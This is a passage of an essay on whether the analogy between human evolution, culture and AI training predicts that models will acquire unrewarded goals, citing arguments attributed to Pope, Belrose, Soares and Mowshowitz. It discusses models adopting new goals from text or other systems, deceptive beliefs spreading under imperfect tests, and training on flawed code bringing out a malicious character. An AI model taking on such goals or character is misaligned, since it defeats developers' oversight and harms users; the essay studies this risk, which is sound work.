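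Belrose answered that people needed thousands of years of cultural evolution even to form the concept of a long future they could affect. Both explanations could be true, since Bostrom may have reasoned his way to his goal using concepts he could not have developed alone.

A better version of step 2 would therefore be that people reach new goals by reflecting on their drives and on the ideas they have inherited. Nobody has observed what an intelligent person raised without any culture would come to value, so human history can't show how far reflection gets by itself. Step 3 would then require training to produce a mind that both reflects and has inherited ideas to reflect on.

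### Natural selection built the minds that ideas spread through

Defenders of the original argument can reply that natural selection still indirectly caused the spread of costly ideas, because it produced brains that copy prestigious people and crave approval. A comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes genes as supplying the brain's basic structure and rewards, and culture as supplying the data, which do more to determine the resulting mind. Human rewards have changed little since culture began, while ideas have evolved to fit them.

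This reply restores step 1 and explains it better because, as Boyd and Richerson argue, people who rely on imitation are bound to adopt some harmful ideas. The corresponding risk for AI is that training may produce a model that behaves well but readily adopts new goals from what it reads or from other systems. Such a model could acquire an unrewarded goal without much reasoning of its own.

The reply does not restore step 2, since it still has the goals themselves coming from other people. It also does not show that developers will fail in the same way. Pope notes that natural selection does not intervene when a person is learning something that will harm their fitness. Developers can test whether a model is easily converted to a cause and then retrain or warn it, although they can test only for the kinds of influence they think of.

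### A fast optimizer under slow supervision

Another reply to people who cite culture as a reason to worry less about AI is that a second optimizer makes matters worse, because it adds another way for a mind's goals to change.

In Mowshowitz's version of this reply, survival and reproduction do constrain culture, since a way of life that leaves too few people to carry it on will die out, but this has not kept culture in line with genetic fitness. He thinks the constraint worked better when culture changed slowly. Monastic movements, for example, limited their own size. When values can change several times within a generation, the loss of descendants comes too late to correct them.

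Developers might face the same difficulty if ideas or training data changed faster than they could check the results. Pope's own essay partly supports this worry. He thought the riskier of his two routes to rapid progress was for AI to refine its own training data repeatedly, because models get their values much more from data than from architecture, and feedback could move models away from human values. He still considered the risk manageable, because training a model on an action mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances. But he admitted that the longer-term effects of training models on earlier models' output were harder to predict.

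Selection by developers could also go wrong even when their tests are fairly good. In Eicher's simulation, the set of deceptive beliefs that took over the population still varied when the correlation between test scores and real value was as high as 0.8.

This reply restores the conclusion in step 4 by a different route. A model could come to pursue unrewarded goals because something selected among ideas or models after its training, even if neither reflection nor the original training criterion played a part. The argument then depends on selection continuing after training, and so far there is little good evidence of that outside arranged experiments.

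A second optimizer can also correct the first, as Hutterite customs do by keeping families large. Likewise, people choosing among AI models might abandon those with harmful goals. Whether a second optimizer increases the danger depends on what it favours and on whether anyone can influence it.

### Human text as a model's culture

A defender can also argue that the cultural objection exaggerates the difference between people and models, because models have a culture of their own. Pretraining gives them inherited ideas to reflect on, as the revised steps require. A model can use the concept of the distant future without thousands of years of cultural development.

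This largely restores the parallel between a person and a model, but the parallel is the one Pope preferred, between a human lifetime and a training run. The order also differs. From birth, a child's innate rewards influence which ideas it takes from other people, whereas developers apply most of a model's rewards after pretraining. Training therefore applies several criteria in turn, and the later ones act on a model that can already represent many human goals.

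Soares could use this reply only by giving up his claim that models' goals are a nearly free parameter. If models get their goals largely from human text, that text constrains what the goals can be, and the unwanted ones should mostly be familiar from human writing, as Anthropic expects.

Belrose draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts. She argues that if people got their long-range goals by learning to think in certain ways, developers who want a model to have such goals can train it to imitate that thinking. This would work only if developers could choose which parts of human thought a model imitates, and the experiments in which flawed code brought out a malicious character suggest that they cannot always do so.

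Training on human text can explain how a model starts out with a human ideology. Someone defending the comparison would still need separate evidence that selection continues before using the history of human culture to forecast what will happen with AI.
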